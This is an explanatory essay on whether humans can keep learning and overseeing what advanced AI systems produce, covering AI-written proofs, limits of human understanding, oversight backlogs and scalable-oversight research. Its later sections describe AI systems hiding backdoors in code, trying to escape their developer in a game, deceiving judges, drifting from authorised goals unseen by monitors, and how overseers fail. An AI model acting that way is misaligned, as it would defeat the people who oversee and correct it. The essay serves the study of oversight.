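Some mathematicians complain that AI-generated proofs are hard to interpret. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues looked for a systematic difference between AI and human proofs that might help explain this. They asked three language models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, an ancient Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few basic assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The models saw each proposition and the results they could cite, but not Euclid's proof.

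The researchers compared the earlier results that two proofs cited by dividing the number cited by both proofs by the number cited by at least one. If a human proof cites A, B and C and a model's proof cites B, C, D and E, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. The average similarity was about 0.68 between runs of Opus and about 0.37 between those runs and the human baseline, Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid.

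About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models tended to argue from these foundations and rely less on theorems Euclid had already proved. However, about 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same logical path as the human proof and differed only in the level of detail. About 27% took a different logical path, and this was more common when the human proof was long.

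The headline comparison has three weaknesses. The figure of 0.68 compares a model with itself, although the researchers report that different models also resembled one another more than they resembled the human proofs. The study used only one human text, so it can't show how much two human mathematicians would differ. The researchers also told the models to list everything they used, whereas Heath often left basic assumptions unstated, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

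The study did not test whether readers found the models' proofs harder to follow. A proof that starts from basic assumptions might suit a beginner, while an expert would rather see a familiar theorem applied in one step.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Many mathematicians think the purpose of a proof is human understanding. William Thurston argued this in 1994, and Moradifam (2026) cites him in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* to argue that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, not just on producing formal arguments. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists signed an open letter calling problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for insight (quoted by Li and colleagues).

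Klainerman illustrates the difference with equations of the fifth degree. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from roots can solve them. Évariste Galois later used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations such formulas can solve. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. But the example also shows that a proof can settle a question before anyone has a theory that explains the answer.

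Gamburd worries that this theory may never be developed for some machine proofs. Training in formal mathematics rewards proofs that the checker accepts, whether or not they are readable. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar effect on school mathematics when they rewarded a model only for correct answers.

There are other reasons to value a proof that nobody understands. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof of it would establish them all. Moradifam notes that mathematicians already use the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups without expecting any one person to hold either proof in mind. Gamburd replies that people devised and understood the strategy of the four-colour proof, and left only tedious checking to a computer.

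Knowing the answer can also help people find the explanation. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine people who wrote the unit distance paper, believes that a similar group of experts could have found the counterexample with similar effort. But without the model's claim, they would have had no particular reason to look for one. Being told only that the conjecture was false would have been one of Gowers's hints.

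Park makes a separate case for preserving human expertise, whatever one thinks proofs are for. He argues that understanding, unlike a proof, is a capacity that takes years to train and that a country can't rebuild on demand. He points out that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026 and that Harvard cut its intake by more than half. His essay is a plea for American research funding and doesn't estimate how many experts are enough, but his example of the failed Lean proof supports him, because someone had to know the number theory to see that the placeholders proved nothing.

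Specialists in formal proof could certify the Riemann result in a day without understanding it because mathematicians had already agreed on what the hypothesis says and written it into Mathlib. But if an open-ended system posed its own questions, there would often be no agreed statement to check its theorems against. People would then need to know the subject well enough to tell whether a theorem means what the system claims and whether it was worth proving.

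## Whether the requirement can hold once systems outpace human comprehension

Mathematicians may in time explain every proof that AI systems found in 2026, but the human-learnability requirement also has to work for later systems. Some ideas might be beyond any human mind. AI systems might produce artifacts faster than people can learn them, even if people could learn any one of them. Developers might stop enforcing the requirement because their rivals ignore it. Better teaching would help people learn faster, but it can't teach a concept that no human mind could grasp, and it won't help if developers don't wait for people to learn.

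### Ideas beyond human minds

In an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that people can understand anything that any other being can. He reasons that a brain is a general-purpose computer, so in principle it could run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. If some being had special hardware for a certain kind of insight, that hardware would also be a computer, and people could build a device that did the same job.

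In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch applies this argument to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies, in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that people can understand such things with the help of computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

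The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons exist. Evolution gave each kind of mind its own strengths and blind spots, so McGinn sees no guarantee that human minds are open to everything. He thinks people can never form the concept that would explain how the brain produces consciousness. He adds that a mind can recognise a problem without being able to grasp the solution, as children often do.

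In the London Review of Books essay *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, Jerry Fodor describes McGinn's view that people either aren't smart enough for the problem or are smart in the wrong way. More speed and memory might help in the first case. In the second, Deutsch would add new hardware or a new program to the brain, which makes it a different mind. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect. By that standard, quantum theory isn't beyond apes either. McGinn's definition concerns minds with the abilities they already have, so both could be right. People might be unable to grasp an idea with their current brains but able to grasp it with altered ones, and overseers of AI systems have only their current brains.

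A fairer test of the two positions lets people use aids such as paper and computers. Paper removes most limits on storage, so almost anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers with it, though hardly anyone can in their head. But a person can follow every step without seeing what the steps achieve. An objection on the post's LessWrong page describes a kindergartner who could learn all the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for, and who couldn't work them out again after forgetting them. Paper and computers greatly extend what people can calculate, but they do much less to extend how much a person can take in at once.

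Better notation can help people understand more. People who wrote numbers in Roman numerals usually multiplied XLVII by XXXVI on a counting board, whereas a child today can multiply 47 by 36 with a pencil. What looked like a limit on minds was partly a limit on symbols, which supports Deutsch's view. But notation can only shorten things that have a pattern. An engine controller might work because of 10,000 separate adjustments that follow no common rule. Anyone could look up a single adjustment, but no notation would turn the list into an idea that a person could remember and use. People would struggle to understand such a controller because it has too many separate details, not because it is beyond human minds in McGinn's sense.

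Instruments extend the senses, as when a camera shows infrared light in visible colours. McGinn accepts this but distinguishes what a creature can perceive from what it can conceive. He imagines a mind that forms ideas only by copying its perceptions. Such a mind could never arrive at the idea of an atom, though people did. John Locke believed the true science of matter would always be out of reach, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. That is a reason to be cautious about any claim that people will never understand something.

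Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply to McGinn that a psychological limit on understanding doesn't establish a limit on what people can represent. Many physicists find quantum mechanics baffling, for example, but they can use it to predict experiments and find mistakes in one another's calculations, and they would pass most tests of understanding. Collaboration can also give a group abilities that none of its members has. But a thousand chimpanzees would get no closer to quantum theory than one would, so collaboration only helps minds that can already share complex ideas.

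No experiment could show that an idea is beyond human understanding. One expert learning it would show that it isn't, but even if every expert failed for ten years, they might only need more time or better notation. Developers don't have to settle the question, because they can set a deadline. For example, if nobody passes a test on an artifact within six months, the system isn't allowed to build on it, whatever the reason nobody passed.

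### Concepts that only a model uses

AI systems may already use concepts that people lack. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a *xeno-representation* as a distinction that a language model uses internally but no human concept adequately captures. The definition excludes ideas that people were merely unlikely to think of. For example, the chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero would not count, because the grandmasters could apply them.

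The formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. Any description is a finite string of symbols, so there are only as many possible descriptions as whole numbers. If a model could be in infinitely many internal states, there would be more ways than that to divide the states into two groups, so some divisions would have no description. A real computer has a finite number of states, N, and 2<sup>N</sup> ways to divide them. Each division then has a description, but usually a very long one, because there aren't enough short descriptions for most divisions. For example, 40 on/off units have about 1.1 trillion states, and listing which group each state belongs to takes one bit per state, or about 137 gigabytes.

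Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most such divisions are arbitrary and play no part in a model's computation. The count also can't show that a model uses anything indescribable, because a model can use only distinctions that its weights compute, and the weights are a finite description. Pierucci and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether models use distinctions that people can write down but not interpret.

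One proposed way to find concepts unfamiliar to people is to look for an internal structure that researchers can find reliably in different contexts and that changes what the model does when altered, but whose meaning they can describe only in weak or unstable ways. Unstable descriptions might only result from a poor method or the wrong examples. Researchers mostly find familiar concepts in models, but this is weak evidence that unfamiliar ones are absent, because most methods begin with a human concept and search for it.

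Overseers could still make some use of a structure they can't interpret. If engineers notice that a certain pattern appears inside a bridge-designing model just before it produces designs that fail stress tests, they can reject those designs, or try suppressing the pattern, without knowing what it represents. This gives them some control but teaches them nothing about bridges. They also have to notice the connection first. Pierucci and colleagues warn that monitors look for categories people can name, such as deception or harmful intent, and may miss other distinctions that affect behaviour.

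### Artifacts that arrive too fast

The requirement could fail even if people were able to learn each artifact on its own. If a system produces 100 artifacts a week and its overseers can absorb 5, the backlog of unlearned artifacts grows by 95 a week and reaches 4,940 after a year. Clearing it would take another 19 years, even if the system stopped producing more.

If output starts at 100 artifacts a week and doubles every four months, it reaches 800 a week after a year. With steady growth, the system produces about 17,500 artifacts during that year, and people learn 260 of them. By the end of the year, they are learning fewer than 1 in 100 new ones.

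Learning faster doesn't help for long if a system's output doubles every four months. Even if people could keep up at first, a teaching method that made them learn ten times as fast would let them keep up for only about 13 months. Adding people is harder still, because training an expert takes years. The doubling time is an illustrative assumption. Real systems may grow more slowly, and many of their artifacts may be trivial variations on one another.

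Developers could enforce the requirement by slowing the system to 5 artifacts a week, which is 1/20 of its speed at the start of the year and 1/160 of its speed at the end. The system could use the spare capacity to improve each artifact or prepare lessons about it.

Another option is to let the system run at full speed and have people learn a selection of its artifacts. If the system is allowed to build only on the selected artifacts, the requirement still holds, and people can choose from a larger range. If it is allowed to build on the others too, the requirement no longer applies to most of what it does.

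If people can study only some of a system's artifacts, somebody has to choose which ones before anyone has studied them. Suppose a system produces 800 artifacts in a week and 8 of them are important. An automatic filter catches 90% of the important ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags about 47 in total. Overseers who can study 5 of the 47 will, on average, get to fewer than one of the eight important ones. A more accurate filter would help, but developers can measure its accuracy only if people have studied some of the artifacts it rejected.

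### Pressure to drop the requirement

Even when people could keep up, they may not, because their employer would rather move faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on using AI to do AI research, defines an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. It notes that organisations may forgo oversight they could provide, because of the cost or through negligence. Suppose a laboratory's research needs 400 hours of review a week, and its staff could provide 300 but provide only 100. The gap is 300 hours. The laboratory would need more reviewers or better tools to provide 100 of those hours, but it has chosen not to provide the other 200.

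Competition can lead every company to drop the requirement even if all of them would prefer not to. Imagine two companies that each earn $5 billion if both keep the requirement. If only one drops it, that company earns $8 billion and the other earns $1 billion. If both drop it, accidents become more likely and each can expect to earn $3 billion. Each company earns more by dropping the requirement whatever the other does, so both drop it and expect to earn $3 billion instead of $5 billion.

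A fine removes a company's incentive to drop the requirement if the expected penalty is more than the $3 billion it can gain by doing so. If inspectors would catch one violation in four, the fine has to be more than $12 billion. The incentive is also weaker if understanding a system's output helps people get better results, as it did when mathematicians read FunSearch's programs and found a better search.

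Oversight can also decline without anyone deciding to end it. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who must approve each action an AI agent proposes stop paying close attention after many requests. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents sometimes assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The figure doesn't measure how well the engineers understand what they approve.

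Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that because developers commonly train models on human feedback, training may reinforce poor work that tired users approve. Much of the evidence they cite consists of users' own reports and early studies of everyday tools. It doesn't measure how fast people would lose track of an open-ended system, but such a system would be harder to oversee than a coding assistant.

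Existing rules mostly require somebody to be present. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

Inspectors can't see whether people understand an artifact, so an enforceable version of the requirement would have to specify something they can observe, such as whether five people from outside the company passed a test on it without AI help. The rule would also have to apply before the system builds on an artifact. If it applied only to public releases, a company could let its system advance internally far beyond what people understand. Inspectors would therefore need records of which earlier artifacts each new one uses, and someone independent would need the power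 to stop a run.

For a learning requirement to hold, rivals would have to follow it too. Reid and colleagues distinguish between AI agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. One company can impose a learning requirement on its own agents, and a group can write one into its agreement. On the open internet, there may be nobody with the authority to impose it. To keep overseers alert, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating them, training them to notice fatigue and adding deliberate pauses. These measures take time, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to skip them.

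### AI observers in place of people

If people can't learn every artifact, an AI observer could study the artifacts and report what it finds. People would know what it reported and how often its earlier reports had been right. But that record would come from artifacts people could check, so it would be weak evidence about those they couldn't, which are the ones they need the observer for.

A second AI observer doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Li, Liu and colleagues consider a monitor that reads only a system's own record of its inputs, outputs and internal states. If two runs could leave identical records, but the system has drifted from its authorised goal in only one of them, the monitor must give the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record would not fix this. Similarly, a reader can't tell from a paper alone whether a plausible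 reference is real, and has to look for the cited work.

The missing information has to come from an *anchor* outside the system, such as a measurement, a set of reliable labels or a goal that people have authorised. An AI observer with access to a laboratory could therefore catch mistakes that an observer reading only the system's log would miss. People still have to decide what the observer should look for and whether the goal itself needs to change.

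Li, Liu and colleagues also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is right with probability at least p, given that all earlier steps were right, then L steps are all right with probability at least p<sup>L</sup>. To keep this figure at or above a target τ, the gap between checks can be at most

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

If a system gets each step right with probability p = 0.95, and the target probability τ of no mistakes between checks is 0.5, overseers can go at most L = 13 steps between checks. Raising the target to 0.9 reduces L to 2. If the system produces 800 artifacts a week and each counts as a step, that means 400 checks a week. Overseers with time for only 5 could meet the 0.9 target only if the system made a mistake in fewer than about 1 in 1,500 artifacts.

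### How the capability gap affects oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. In Mafia, the Guards are villagers who try to identify a secret killer. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from the company that built it. In Debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the Guard chooses between them.

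They gave each model ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A Guard with rating E<sub>G</sub> beats a Houdini with rating E<sub>H</sub> with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins one game in 11. Skill in a particular game may rise faster or more slowly than general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted the relationship between the two for each game. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the first Guard's, using intermediate Guards where they would help.

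| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimate for Debate is much higher than those for the other games, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so it reflects almost no skill on the Guard's part. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

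The games also differ in who gains from greater ability. In Debate, better models made better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped Houdini more than the Guard because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect. These were short games in which the researchers told the models to deceive, and all the overseers were models. The results show that oversight can weaken quickly as the gap in ability widens, but they don't give the odds that a team of people with tools would succeed.

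The risk of losing control also accumulates over repeated rounds of oversight. If each round fails with probability f, and a single failure means losing control permanently, the chance of keeping control for k rounds is (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>. If rounds are weekly and each succeeds 99% of the time, that chance falls below one half after 69 weeks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a weak overseer can sometimes judge a much stronger model with the right help. The researchers had a strong model answer programming and logic problems. A critic then said whether it agreed with the answer and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with a judge that heard only the strong model defending its own answer, and scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers.

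The critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairs of models, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions. It made no significant difference in the other two pairs. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The gap in problem-solving ability between the two models did not predict which pairs would benefit. The critic helped a judge that solved only 12.5% of the logic problems, when the model it was judging solved 62.5%. It did not help in a pair whose models solved 52% and 65% of the programming problems.

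Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic was present and treated its opinion as evidence. People who trust an AI observer without checking its claims might make the same mistake, although Elasky and colleagues tested only models. They caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A program could also verify the answers to their problems, so it isn't clear that debate would work as well for a new theory.

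### Chains of translators

Developers could also divide a large gap in understanding into smaller ones. The strongest system would explain its artifact to a slightly weaker model, which would explain it to a weaker one still, until the explanation was simple enough for people. However long the chain is, the first of these weaker models has to understand everything the strongest system produces.

The calculations by Engels and colleagues show when such a chain could help. They study *nested scalable oversight*, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Suppose that game skill rises point for point with general ability, and that the final system is d points above the first overseer. Suppose also that the game favours an overseer by a points when both sides are equally able. If n equal steps cover the gap, the chance that every step succeeds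 is

[1 / (1 + 10<sup>(d/n − a)/400</sup>)]<sup>n</sup>.

In both columns of the table, a single overseer would succeed 9.1% of the time.

| Steps in the chain | Game favours the overseer by 800 points, system 1,200 points ahead | Game favours neither side, system 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 83.1% | 0.2% |

A chain can therefore bridge a very large gap if catching a misleading explanation is much easier than writing one. Otherwise, each extra step adds another chance to fail. The formula treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that they may not be. For instance, if one translator leaves out a danger, every later translator will work from an account that omits it.

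People at the end of a chain of translations know only what the last translation contains. If each of five translators keeps 95% of the important qualifications it receives, readers get about 77% of the original ones and don't know which are missing. Kim and Lee's translation experiment doesn't show how many would be kept, because it required only that the final answer stay the same.

One possible check is to have a separate model reconstruct the original artifact from the final translation and compare the two. Pierucci and colleagues describe a similar test in which researchers turn a model's internal activity into ordinary language and back. A poor reconstruction shows that the translation lost something, but a good one is less conclusive because two models might share a code that people misread. So people would also need to test some translations against the artifact's real behaviour.

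### Understanding principles but not details

Overseers could understand artifacts the way a doctor can understand how vaccines prepare the immune system without knowing the structure of every protein in them. If the 100 artifacts a week are solar cells that all rely on the same five principles, such as a coating that reduces reflection, people who can absorb five ideas a week can keep up. They would know why these cells work and what might make them fail, but not everything in a particular cell.

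Overseers can check the principles by using them to predict how much electricity each cell will produce before an independent laboratory tests it. If 92 predictions are close and 8 are not, people should study those 8 first. This check also protects overseers from a system that offers a simple but false account of its designs, because a false account would probably lead to bad predictions.

The check covers only what the laboratory measures. A cell might perform as predicted but contain a material that becomes toxic after ten years. The approach also fails if the artifacts don't share any principles, as with an engine controller that depends on 10,000 unrelated adjustments. In that case people could insist on a simpler controller and accept worse performance, or use the better one without understanding it.

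### Accepting verified results

People already use some results without knowing every detail of why they are true, such as the four-colour theorem, where a computer did the tedious checking. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs written by an AI system. It is easier to trust than an AI observer because it applies fixed rules that people can inspect, and it doesn't become less reliable when the system writing the proofs becomes more capable.

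*FormalJudge* (2026) describes an attempt to bring this advantage to the oversight of AI agents. The researchers tested whether judges could detect deception in records of agents' behaviour. Language models that judged the records directly became less accurate as the agents grew larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. In FormalJudge, the language model only extracts simple facts from the record, and a logic program draws conclusions from them. Its accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size, even when a model with 7 billion parameters judged one with 72 billion.

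A language model still has to get the facts right, and the rules have to cover the kind of deception that occurs. The benchmark contained six known types, but an open-ended system may produce something nobody has written rules for. For example, a proof might guarantee that a new database program never loses a record, while the program also sends a copy of every record to another company. The proof would be correct, but people who didn't understand the program might never have thought to rule out the copying.
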